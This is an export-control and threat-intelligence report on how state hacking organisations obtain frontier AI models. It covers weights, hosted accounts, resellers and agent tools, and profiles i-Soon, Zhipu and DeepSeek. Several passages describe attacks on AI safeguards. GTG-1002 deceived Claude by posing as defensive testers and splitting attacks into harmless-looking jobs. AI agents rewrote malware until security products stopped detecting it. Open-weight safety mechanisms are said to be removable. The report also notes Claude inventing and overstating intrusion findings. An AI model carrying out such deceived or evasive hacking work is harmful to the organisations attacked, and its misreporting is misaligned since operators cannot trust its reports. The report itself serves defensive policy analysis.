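# Keeping frontier AI out of the hands of state-sponsored hackers: transfer routes, export controls and access rules

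## What can be transferred, and what an export control does

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Some can now find software flaws and write exploits, which are code or procedures that use a flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. Defenders use this ability to find and patch weaknesses in their own systems. It is just as useful to state-sponsored hacking organisations (the government units, front companies and contractors that break into computer systems for a state).

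In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed that GTG-1002, a group it attributed to the Chinese state, had used its coding agent in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale outside a laboratory. The group used a commercial product, so it did not need a stolen model or smuggled hardware.

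Governments have long used export controls to try to keep militarily useful technology from rivals. These laws require official permission before certain goods, software or knowledge go abroad, and AI models fit them awkwardly. A transfer, in the broad sense, is any event that gives a new party use of a capability. Each country's law defines what counts as an export, and many transfers fall outside those definitions.

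### Four things that can change hands

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has them can run and change the model on their own machines without the developer's help or knowledge. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a new holder can do: train the model further for a different purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, build it into an agent, and pass the result on. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Closed weights can also leak or be stolen, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

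The supplier cannot take weights back once they are released. Hosting sites can delete the download page, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stops many casual users, but anyone who has saved a copy still has it and can post it elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse that decision. It adds that the developer can no longer monitor the model's use, spot patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. This admission is somewhat more credible because several of the contributors work for Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself.

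Running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk to concentrate among well-resourced actors. State-sponsored hackers are often well resourced, so this barrier offers little protection against them.

With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers and the customer uses the model over the internet, either in an app or through an API, which lets the customer's own software send requests to the model. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which adapts its behaviour without handing over the weights. The customer has only an account and whatever the model has already produced. The provider can still update safety filters, revoke access, monitor patterns of use, or shut the system down (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

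A supplier can end hosted access, but it cannot undo what the access has already yielded. An exploit written with a model still works after the provider closes the user's account. The provider also has to know whom to cut off. When the United States ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep two models from foreign persons, the company could not separate those users at short notice and switched the models off for everyone. Outsiders are even less able to identify such users, because most of the evidence is in the provider's own logs. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that a foreign adversary may get what it wants by prompting a public model, and that doing so leaves little evidence for anyone else to discover.

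An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps of a task by itself. A hacking tool built on a model works the same way, with software that feeds the model targets, runs its commands and collects the results. The operators of GTG-1002 built such a framework around Anthropic's coding agent and deceived the model into treating the work as defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the operators delegated an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to it, from reconnaissance and stealing credentials to sorting the stolen data. Their tools were unsophisticated and largely open source.

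Anyone who receives such a tool keeps the software around the model for good, but can lose access to the model if a provider hosts it. The provider can close the account, and the tool then stops working until its operators connect it to another model. If the tool runs on downloaded weights, nobody outside can switch it off. An analyst who learns that a contractor has sold an "AI hacking tool" should therefore ask which model it uses and whose servers the model runs on.

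The know-how to train a frontier model is the least tangible of the four. It consists of methods, working notes and the judgement of people who have done it before, and it spreads through documents, conversation and staff who change employers. The recipient learns how to make new models, and no supplier can revoke what someone has learned. Woodward and Rogoyski draw a lesson from the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as a munition. The knowledge spread anyway through academic publication and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls. The parallel is imperfect because encryption software ran on an ordinary computer, while a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. This is the slowest of the four routes because the recipient also needs computing power and money to produce a frontier model.

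### How an export control works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main United States rules on exporting items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers them. Under BIS's *Part 732*, the guide to using the regulations, an exporter's duties depend on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

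Before any of that, the EAR have to apply. Under BIS's *Part 734* they cover items in the United States, items of United States origin anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with American components or technology. They do not cover published information and software, an exclusion of obvious importance for open-weight models. The regulations also reach further than shipments across a border:

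- Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, which BIS treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.
- Sending an item on from one foreign country to another is a re-export.
- A change of end user or end use within one foreign country is an in-country transfer. A foreign company that passes an American item to its own country's intelligence service makes one.

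An exporter first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a classification number and the reasons for controlling it. The exporter then checks those reasons against a chart of countries. Entry 6A007, for instance, carries national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism controls. If the chart marks any of those reasons for the destination, the exporter needs a licence or must qualify for an exception. Goods that fall under the EAR but are not on the list are labelled EAR99, and the chart imposes no licence requirement on them.

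A second list, the Entity List, names persons and addresses that BIS reasonably believes to be involved in activities contrary to the national security or foreign policy of the United States, or to pose a significant risk of becoming involved. An exporter may need a licence to send a listed party something that it could send without one to an unlisted firm in the same country.

End-use controls work without either list. They require a licence because of who will use an item or for what purpose, even when the item is EAR99. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) gives the example of an unlisted commodity bound for a military end use. BIS can also send an individual company an is-informed letter, which notifies it that a specified export now needs a licence. The June 2026 order to Anthropic took this form. For hacking,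 end-use controls are the most promising part of the system, because they could in principle cover an ordinary commercial subscription. But they apply only if the transaction counts as an export, re-export or transfer. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), notes that three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had put remote access to cloud software outside the definition so long as no technology or source code was transferred.

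A licence is permission for a particular transaction, often with conditions. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review applications, and according to the Congressional Research Service, an agency that makes no recommendation within thirty days counts as having no objection. Licensing policy can change while the list stays the same. In January 2026, a policy change reopened a path for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls that month an inflection point because of this and one other development.

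BIS's *Penalties* lists a criminal maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation of export controls. The civil maximum, as of January 2025, was $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, after which no one else may lawfully take part in an export transaction with it. The legal news site Mondaq reports a civil penalty of about $252.5 million, twice the value of the underlying deals, over semiconductor products that reached China through South Korea. Penalties that large give exporters a strong reason to comply, but they don't recover what was transferred. For weights in particular, an export control is effective only if it prevents the transfer.

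### Access rules, sanctions and AI safety laws

Other rules can also keep a hacker away from a model, and a compliance lead has to check each of them separately.

A provider's own access rules are private policy. The company chooses whom to serve, can demand proof of identity, and can hold its strongest models back from the public, as Zhang notes that Anthropic did with its Mythos model over cybersecurity concerns. The usual penalty for breaking the rules is a closed account. The company can tighten or relax these rules within hours, without waiting for a regulator.

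Sanctions restrict dealings with a specific target, such as a country, a company or a named person. In the United States, the Treasury Department administers them under regulations separate from the EAR. A sale that needs no licence from BIS may therefore still breach sanctions.

Domestic AI safety laws mostly concern developers' conduct at home. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern and reduce risk, and the European Union's AI Act requires documentation and transparency. Zhang finds that governments addressing cyber misuse have so far mostly enforced transparency and seldom prescribed specific technical measures. Such disclosure helps outsiders judge a developer's precautions but does not determine which foreign customers the developer may serve.

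### What "less regulated jurisdiction" means

To call a country "less regulated" is of little use to an export official until someone specifies what is missing. For transfers to hacking organisations, four gaps matter:

- **No control on weights.** A developer can send model weights abroad without a licence.
- **No check on end use.** No licence requirement depends on who will use a model or for what.
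- **No duty to report misuse.** A provider that discovers hackers among its customers can keep the discovery to itself.
- **No barrier between developer and security services.** Intelligence or military units can obtain a domestic developer's model, by request or by order, without an independent check.

A country can have some of these gaps and not others. The United States, for example, has end-use controls but in practice no control on weights. In January 2025, BIS's AI Diffusion Rule introduced a control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the rule. The rule is still legally in effect, although Woodward and Rogoyski describe it as rescinded and most people in the industry treat it that way. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026),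 a decision by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, found that the rule remains in effect until the department completes a formal repeal, and that the department had not taken the necessary steps. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) also found no formal rescission, and the provision on foreign-produced weights was still in BIS's text of 17 August 2026.

A government can restrict what its companies export while drawing on the same companies for its own forces. China imposes export controls of its own, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, and could restrict future models from its firms. It has also pursued military-civilian fusion, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a programme to apply commercial technologies to military advances.

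Export law does not make up for a missing barrier of that sort, because a developer can hand a model to its own government's hackers without anything crossing a border. The American rules have the same limit. Under BIS's *Part 734*, a transfer of software within the United States to a recipient who is not a foreign person is not an export. A duty to report misuse is also limited, because it binds only a provider that can see the misuse. A company that hosts its model is far better able to do so than one whose weights are already on other people's machines.

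### Timeline, October 2022 to November 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States tightens controls on advanced chips for China | Woodward and Rogoyski |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule | GAO |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce Department announces non-enforcement of the rule | GAO |
| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic discloses the GTG-1002 campaign | Woodward and Rogoyski |
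| January 2026 | Licensing reopens a path for H200 chip sales to China | Institute for Security and Technology |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department sends Anthropic an is-informed letter | Mayer Brown |
| 26 June 2026 | Second letter exempts certain trusted partners | Mayer Brown |
| November 2026 | Concordia AI and Z.AI publish a risk framework for open-weight models | Tse and colleagues |

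## Identifying a state hacking organisation behind a customer or partner

An exporter can apply an end-use control only if it knows who the end user is, and state hacking organisations rarely buy under their own names. In China, three bodies commission most of the hacking that Western governments attribute to the state: the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the main civilian intelligence service; the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which runs the police; and the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Since April 2024, the PLA's hackers have belonged to its Cyberspace Force. The Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025) places this force directly under the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body.

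These agencies can use their own officers, set up a front company or hire a private firm. A front company serves one agency. Hainan Xiandun, for example, looked like a technology business, but China Brief's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community* reports that the MSS's department in Hainan province set it up with support from a local university. Private contractors sell to any paying client, and the FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025) describes companies that advertise legitimate security services but also break into networks on tasking from the MSS and MPS. A background check on such a company may find a real business with real customers.

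### The i-Soon leak

In February 2024 an unknown person posted more than 570 internal files from Anxun Information Technology, a Shanghai contractor better known as i-Soon, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The threat researcher Kwiatkowski (2024) writes in *A deep dive into the I-Soon leak* that the firm was founded in 2010 and had 72 staff according to registration documents and about 100 at the time of the leak. Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, found that 70 people carried out attack campaigns for i-Soon, according to heise online's *I-S00N leak*. Even so, Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* describes the firm as relatively small among China's hacking contractors.

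The research group Natto Thoughts counted 120 contracts in the records of i-Soon's Chengdu office. China Brief gives the breakdown:

| Type of client | Contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Police departments and bureaus (MPS) | 66 | 55% |
| State security departments and bureaus (MSS) | 22 | 18% |
| PLA | 1 | 1% |
| Other government agencies, institutes, state-owned enterprises and universities | 31 | 26% |

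The PLA contract was the only one marked secret. Drew Thompson, a former US defence official who also studied the files, found no clients above provincial level. Some state security clients appeared only under designators such as "Yunnan Province Unit 59". A compliance lead who screened for ministry names would have missed these buyers.

i-Soon sold software, stolen data and training. Its platform for covertly extracting email cost 900,000 yuan ($125,000) a year, and a platform for monitoring and controlling Twitter accounts cost 700,000 yuan. In a contract with a police bureau in Xinjiang, the firm offered data on Uyghurs from airlines, telecoms operators and foreign ministries that it had penetrated. It also offered to train the bureau's officers and equip them to run their own hacking operations, so a tool that i-Soon bought could have ended up in a regional police office.

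Most of the Chengdu technical staff earned between 10,000 and 16,000 yuan a month, so the price of a year's licence for the email platform would have covered a year's wages for roughly five to seven of them. Firms that pay this little will probably prefer an AI model that is free to download or cheap to rent.

On 5 March 2025 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment of eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security (MPS). Prosecutors allege that between about 2016 and 2023 the company broke into some targets at the request of the MPS or the Ministry of State Security (MSS), and into others on its own initiative. They say it then sold or tried to sell the stolen data to at least 43 MSS and MPS bureaus, and charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox. Hacking on a contractor's own initiative is a problem for export officials because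 the contractor may acquire a tool for it before any state customer exists, and the exporter could honestly report that it knew of none.

The defendants were at large when the department announced the charges, which no court has tested. Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington suggested the allegations were a "smear". The leaked files support the prosecutors' account of who i-Soon's clients were, but some of the files are sales material, in which i-Soon had reason to exaggerate its abilities.

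### Signs that a customer works for a state

Contractors advertise some of the most useful evidence. BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024) lists the credentials in i-Soon's company presentation, including clearance for classified work on weapons and equipment, registration as a training centre for attack and defence, and a partnership with the China National Vulnerability Database (CNNVD), a state collection of software flaws. Kwiatkowski adds that i-Soon was a certified supplier to the MPS's cybersecurity bureau. A firm that only defends government networks might hold several of the same credentials. They are much stronger evidence of state hacking when the firm also sells something with no defensive use, such as covert access to other people's email.

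A front company's address and owners may reveal more than its product list. In an October report, Recorded Future (2025) judged the Beijing institute BIETA almost certainly state-owned and placed it beside or inside what is almost certainly the MSS headquarters compound. Court records can also help distinguish a contractor from a front. The contractor i-Soon had business disputes with former employees and with a rival, Chengdu 404, whereas a front such as Hainan Xiandun was probably immune from a competitor's lawsuit, according to China Brief.

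Identifying a buyer may not identify everyone who will use the product. Analysts call suppliers that equip several hacking groups "digital quartermasters". One shared tool is ShadowPad, a program that keeps a hidden way into a compromised network. According to Industrial Cyber's *Recorded Future details RedHotel, a prolific Chinese state-sponsored group targeting global organizations*, its first known users, from at least 2015, were contractors with ties to China's Ministry of State Security, who may also have written it. Other Chinese state groups began sharing it in about 2019. An AI hacking tool could spread the same way, so an official who blocks one contractor should also find out whom that contractor supplies.

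Identification is also harder because security companies track hacking groups under their own labels. The FBI lists eight such labels for i-Soon's activity, including Charcoal Typhoon, and none resembles the company's name. In February 2024, days before the leak, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed Charcoal Typhoon's OpenAI accounts, which the group had used to research companies and security tools, debug code and draft text that was probably meant for phishing. If the FBI's matching is right, i-Soon or people close to it were already customers of an American AI provider.

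### How other countries obtain hacking work

The private contractors that hack for China have a wide choice of AI suppliers. They can download a leading Chinese open-weight model, buy support from its developer, or open an account with a foreign provider and look like any other small company. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no comparable AI developers, so their hackers are more likely to depend on foreign models.

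**Russia** does more of its hacking in-house. Its military intelligence service (the GRU), its foreign intelligence service and its security service (the FSB) all run hacking units staffed by their own officers, but they also use outsiders. Documents leaked in 2023 showed the Moscow firm NTC Vulkan developing tools for these services, and in 2017 US prosecutors accused two FSB officers of hiring criminal hackers to break into Yahoo. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that sent requests to Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through the American hosting site Hugging Face. Neither company had to know who was sending the requests. The team attributed the malware with moderate confidence to the GRU group known as APT28.

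Iran's Revolutionary Guards and intelligence ministry rely heavily on small private companies, several of which the US Treasury has sanctioned. These firms resemble i-Soon, but they have no domestic frontier developer. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the state-backed hackers it tracked. Iranian hackers are therefore most likely to use hosted accounts under false or borrowed identities, and to fall back on downloaded weights.

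**North Korea** has almost no private market. Its main hacking groups answer to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a military intelligence agency, and the state also sends technical workers abroad to earn money under false identities. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that such workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies. Because sanctions rule out an open sale, a North Korean user will probably appear to a provider as a freelancer or employee with convincing papers from another country.

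The country therefore affects where an investigation should begin. If the contractor is Chinese, corporate and procurement records may reveal the buyer and its dealings with a domestic AI developer. In the other three cases, the supplier is probably foreign and unaware, so the investigation should start with the provider's account logs.

### A ladder of evidence

Reports about Chinese AI companies often mention "ties" to the military or the intelligence services. The word can refer to anything from a law that applies to every company to a signed contract. The ranking below separates six kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

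| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to cooperate | The state can demand help | Whether it has, since the duty covers every company |
| State shareholding | A state body has a financial interest and perhaps a vote | Whether it directs the company's work |
| Security-research partnership | The developer and a security agency have worked together | Whether the agency received a model |
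| Procurement record | A state unit wants a named model | Whether it got the model, and whether the developer knew |
| Contract with a cyber unit | The developer agreed to supply the unit | Whether it delivered, and whether hackers used the product |
| Observed operational use | Hackers have the capability | How they got it |

Observed operational use is the best evidence of a transfer, but not of the developer's part in it. The malware that called Qwen shows Alibaba's model in use, but the only involvement it shows on Alibaba's part is publishing the model. Officials should look for operational use when deciding whether a hacking unit has a capability. To decide whether to restrict a developer, they need evidence of what the developer agreed to, and a contract is much better evidence of that.

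#### What Chinese law requires

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the usual basis for the lowest rung. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Anyone who obstructs the work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the obstruction is a crime.

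The law does not specify what a company must hand over, and it mentions neither hacking nor AI models. It requires the agencies to respect lawful rights and allows complaints about abuse, but it provides no independent review before a company has to comply, so a Chinese developer would find a request hard to refuse. The text doesn't show that anyone has made such a request, but because of the secrecy clause, a developer's silence doesn't rule one out.

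China's vulnerability-reporting rules, in force since September 2021, require suppliers of network products to report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Nobody may share details of an undisclosed flaw with a foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. The BfV describes the duty more broadly, saying that all companies operating in China must report the flaws they identify and that the reports reach databases open to all the relevant security agencies.

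Under the narrower reading, which follows the text of the rules, an AI developer whose model finds a flaw in someone else's software may report it to the state but does not have to. The rules also give the state no claim on the model itself.

Some companies also supply software flaws under partnerships. i-Soon was a partner of the CNNVD vulnerability database at the lowest of three levels, and the BfV calculates that it had to submit at least five new non-critical flaws a year. According to the same analysis, the database's operator makes such information available to offensive hackers. An AI developer with a similar partnership could keep supplying those hackers with flaws its model finds, without giving them the model.

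### Zhipu

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is the Beijing company behind the GLM open-weight models. American officials have accused it of state ties more persistently than they have accused most of its rivals. BIS added it to the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The listing is a government's conclusion, so it does not count as a separate level of evidence. Anyone screening for the company should also search for its legal names, since OpenSanctions lists it as both *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd* and Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology.

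The legal duty applies to Zhipu as to any Chinese company, and state shareholding adds little to it. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) reports that government bodies hold 4.9 per cent of Zhipu and Tsinghua University, where the company originated, holds 3.5 per cent, while eight shareholders acting together control 30.2 per cent. Government bodies hold much more of Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, with 18.1 per cent of its Beijing company once WireScreen traces the funds back to their owners. Yet of the five start-ups WireScreen examined, only Zhipu was on a US restriction list in February 2025, which suggests that ownership is a poor guide to which companies concern the US government.

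There is some evidence of a research partnership, but it is old and indirect. On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that the China General Technology Research Institute funds academic work on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026) called the alert unprecedented. Bloomberg then identified four Zhipu co-founders, including the chief executive, Zhang Peng, as participants in a project partly funded by the institute. According to EconoTimes' *Four Z.AI Founders Joined Research Partly Funded by Institute Flagged by MI5* (2026), the project ran from 2018 to 2021 on a budget of 2.94 million yuan. It proposed AI systems that would mine social media for emerging events and links between people.

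That is surveillance research, and Bloomberg's account does not show that anyone deployed the tools. The project also began a year before Zhipu existed. MI5 did not mention the company, and said some of the UK-linked academics on the institute's projects may not have known who was paying. China rejected the alert as "imaginary and purely fabricated", a phrase Stan (2026) uses as a title. Zhipu and the four founders did not answer Bloomberg's questions.

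Procurement records show military demand for Zhipu's GLM models, but not for use in hacking. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published an investigation of Chinese AI models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that the investigation cites an October 2024 notice calling for GLM models on a military office network. Recorded Future (2025) had judged in June 2025 that the PLA very likely uses Zhipu's models for intelligence work, along with models from Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI. Two of those companies are American, which is a good reason not to infer from the PLA's use of a model that its developer consented.

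The most serious allegation is in the House report's annex, "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force". According to IANS, the annex states that people associated with the force's 1st Bureau visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand that the bureau's work includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company. American intelligence agencies use that phrase for information that is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough to support a firmer judgement.

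If the visits took place, they are evidence of contact with the kind of unit this search is meant to find, but not of a contract. The report does not describe what the visitors discussed, and a military customer might have come about office software like that in the 2024 notice. The public annex is also very short. In the table of contents that the House Homeland Security Committee published, it starts on the same page as the next annex. A classified annex follows, so the committees may hold better evidence than they have released. IANS did not report a response from Zhipu or Beijing.

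According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the US standards institute NIST rated one of Zhipu's GLM models the most cyber-capable open-weight model released at the time. The Cyberspace Force can download that model publicly. A private channel from Zhipu would matter if it supplied what the public download does not include, such as unreleased models, versions trained for attack, help from engineers, or the flaws that Zhipu's own systems find. An analyst should look for evidence of these, such as a support agreement or a delivery record. So far, a channel between Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force is only suspected, and no public evidence documents a transfer through it.

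Competitors have made similar claims. *OpenAI flags Zhipu AI as China's Digital Silk Road enforcer*, by Gao and Li, reports OpenAI's warning that Zhipu has deep ties with the Chinese government. OpenAI competes with Zhipu for customers abroad, so its warning deserves less weight than a procurement notice that anyone can check.

### DeepSeek

The record for DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, is stronger on procurement and weaker on contact. WireScreen traces a state stake of only 0.28 per cent, held through a national AI fund. Under the reported terms of a June 2026 funding round, however, that is the only outside stake with a vote. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, holds 81.6 per cent.

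A military procurement notice of 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training environment where personnel practise on computer systems. IANS reports that the notice asked for a model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". This documents military demand for an AI model in hacking practice more explicitly than anything public about Zhipu. But the notice only shows what the military wanted to buy, and the committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

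In January 2026 the military sought servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system, and in May it asked for four Chinese model families to work on a network with no internet connection. A hardware vendor or systems integrator could fill such orders with downloaded weights, so DeepSeek may not have been a party to any resulting purchase.

An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, but the government did not publish evidence of a contract. An earlier House Select Committee report, summarised in The National CIO Review's *U.S. House Links DeepSeek to Chinese Military and Tech Misuse*, mainly accused DeepSeek of harvesting American users' data and acquiring restricted technology. Neither of those separate allegations would show that DeepSeek had equipped a hacking unit.

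In late September and early October 2026, an intruder breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used an open-source Chinese AI tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This use in a real attack puts DeepSeek's model on the top rung for capability. The choice of tool does not show whether the attacker worked for a state, because anyone could have downloaded both the tool and the model.

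## Tracing the route by which a model reaches the operators

An analyst who identifies the model used in an attack still has to find out how the attacker got it. The same DeepSeek model can reach a hacker through DeepSeek's own service, through a reseller, as a download, or inside a tool that someone else wrote. The route determines who holds the evidence and who, if anyone, can cut off the hacker's access.

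The table compares six routes. "Documented" in the last column means a company, government or research firm has published a case. "Inferred" means the route is feasible and would suit a state hacking organisation, but nobody has published a confirmed case.

| Route | What passes | Who could notice | Record left | Who could stop it | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted account under a false identity | Use of the model, and whatever it produces | The provider | Registration, payment and usage logs | The provider | Documented for state actors |
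| Unauthorised reseller | Use of the model through someone else's account | The provider, the reseller, or the owner of a stolen account | Provider's logs, which point to the wrong customer; reseller's sales records | The provider, or the owner of the stolen account | Documented only for others |
| Download of open weights | A complete copy of the model | Hardly anyone | At most, a hosting site's download log | Nobody, once copies circulate | State use of open-weight models documented; private copies inferred |
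| Private installation by a domestic developer | A copy of the model, perhaps an unreleased one, with technical help | The developer and the customer | Contracts, invoices and delivery records, often secret | The developer or its government | Inferred |
| Hacking tool built on someone else's model | Software that directs a model | The tool's author, the model's host, the victim | Settings files, the host's logs, traces on the victim's network | The model's host, if it has one | Documented for state actors with their own tools; only for others with ready-made ones |
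| Theft of weights | A complete copy of a closed model | The developer, if it detects the breach | The developer's access and network logs | The developer, before the copy leaves | Inferred |

### A hosted account under a false identity

A provider knows who registered each account, how they paid, where they connected from and usually what they asked the model to do. Most public evidence about this route therefore comes from providers.

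GTG-1002 is the best-known case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the detection to mid-September 2025, two months before the disclosure. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. The company does not offer Claude in China, and it has not published how the operators obtained their accounts. Anthropic reports that they told the model they worked for legitimate security companies, and that they split the attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless in isolation.

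Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did most of the work in between. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. At its peak the operation sent several requests a second, which no human could do by hand. Anthropic based its estimate that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work partly on this speed.

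Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among the roughly thirty targets. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures Claude's share of the effort, and its share of the useful results may have been lower.

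Woodward and Rogoyski report that independent analysts found the attacks novel in their coordination and volume. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. In its account, Anthropic doesn't name victims, explain how it attributed the attacks to the Chinese state, or list technical indicators, such as server addresses, that would let other investigators look for the same intruders. Anthropic also couldn't count work the operators did outside its service, so its percentage estimate may be too high. These gaps weaken the attribution and the percentage more than the evidence for the route, because Anthropic could directly observe how its own accounts were used.

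Closing those accounts may not have ended the espionage. Anthropic found signs that the group had given other teams its access to victims' networks, and those teams could have kept using it without Claude.

A Russian case has better support. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. The group's activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers who, according to the American and British governments, work for Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It used Claude to build phishing sites, run parts of the intrusions and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's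 malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it.

Anthropic published technical indicators for this group. Microsoft had also described one of the group's methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi, in July 2026, so other investigators could compare Anthropic's findings with Microsoft's account.

The same Anthropic report describes a case that an analyst could easily misclassify as state hacking. GTG-10007 was a team of Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, that targeted about fifty organisations and continuously searched for unknown flaws in security products. One part of that search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic calls the work espionage, and some of what the team collected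 matched the interests of a state intelligence service. But Anthropic names no client, and the team's hands-on intrusions were all against victims inside China. An identity check on these users might have shown that they were students using their real names.

Other American providers have caught state hackers using accounts on their services. In June 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts associated with two Chinese groups, APT5 and APT15. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the use of AI by groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia and reports faster reconnaissance, deception of targets and malware development.

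None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The company's restrictions on those models may have worked, or the operators may have got what they needed from weaker ones. GTG-20006 did serious damage with the weaker models, so officials should not treat limits on the strongest models as sufficient.

This route probably looks more common than it is. In a review of Anthropic's data on 832 abusive accounts, the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models and that skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched. Kang Lee's *Dark models* (2026) adds that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products. A hacker who uses a Chinese provider may therefore leave just as many logs without ever appearing in a public report.

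### An unauthorised reseller

Unauthorized resellers sell access to models. Some pool accounts they opened themselves, and others use stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software to the provider. Because buyers never deal with the provider, its logs show only the reseller or the customer whose key was stolen. An investigator who starts from those logs may end up at a company whose only mistake was leaving a key exposed.

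Anthropic describes several criminal and political hackers who used stolen keys. A French-speaking activist relied entirely on them for a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think-tanks. People whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters took a key from one victim and used it against others for about three weeks. In each case the key came from an Anthropic customer, and the attack was carried out through an account in that customer's name.

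The trade in stolen access is growing. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that underground prices for compromised AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. However, Anthropic found one group that sold cheap "Claude" access, sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their account credentials. An invoice for Claude access is therefore weak evidence that the buyer used Claude.

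On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. This is good evidence that attackers now use resold access, but the NCSC was describing attackers in general, not state-sponsored hackers specifically. The House Homeland Security Committee describes actors closer to the Chinese state. It says major Chinese AI developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. They did this for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), not hacking.

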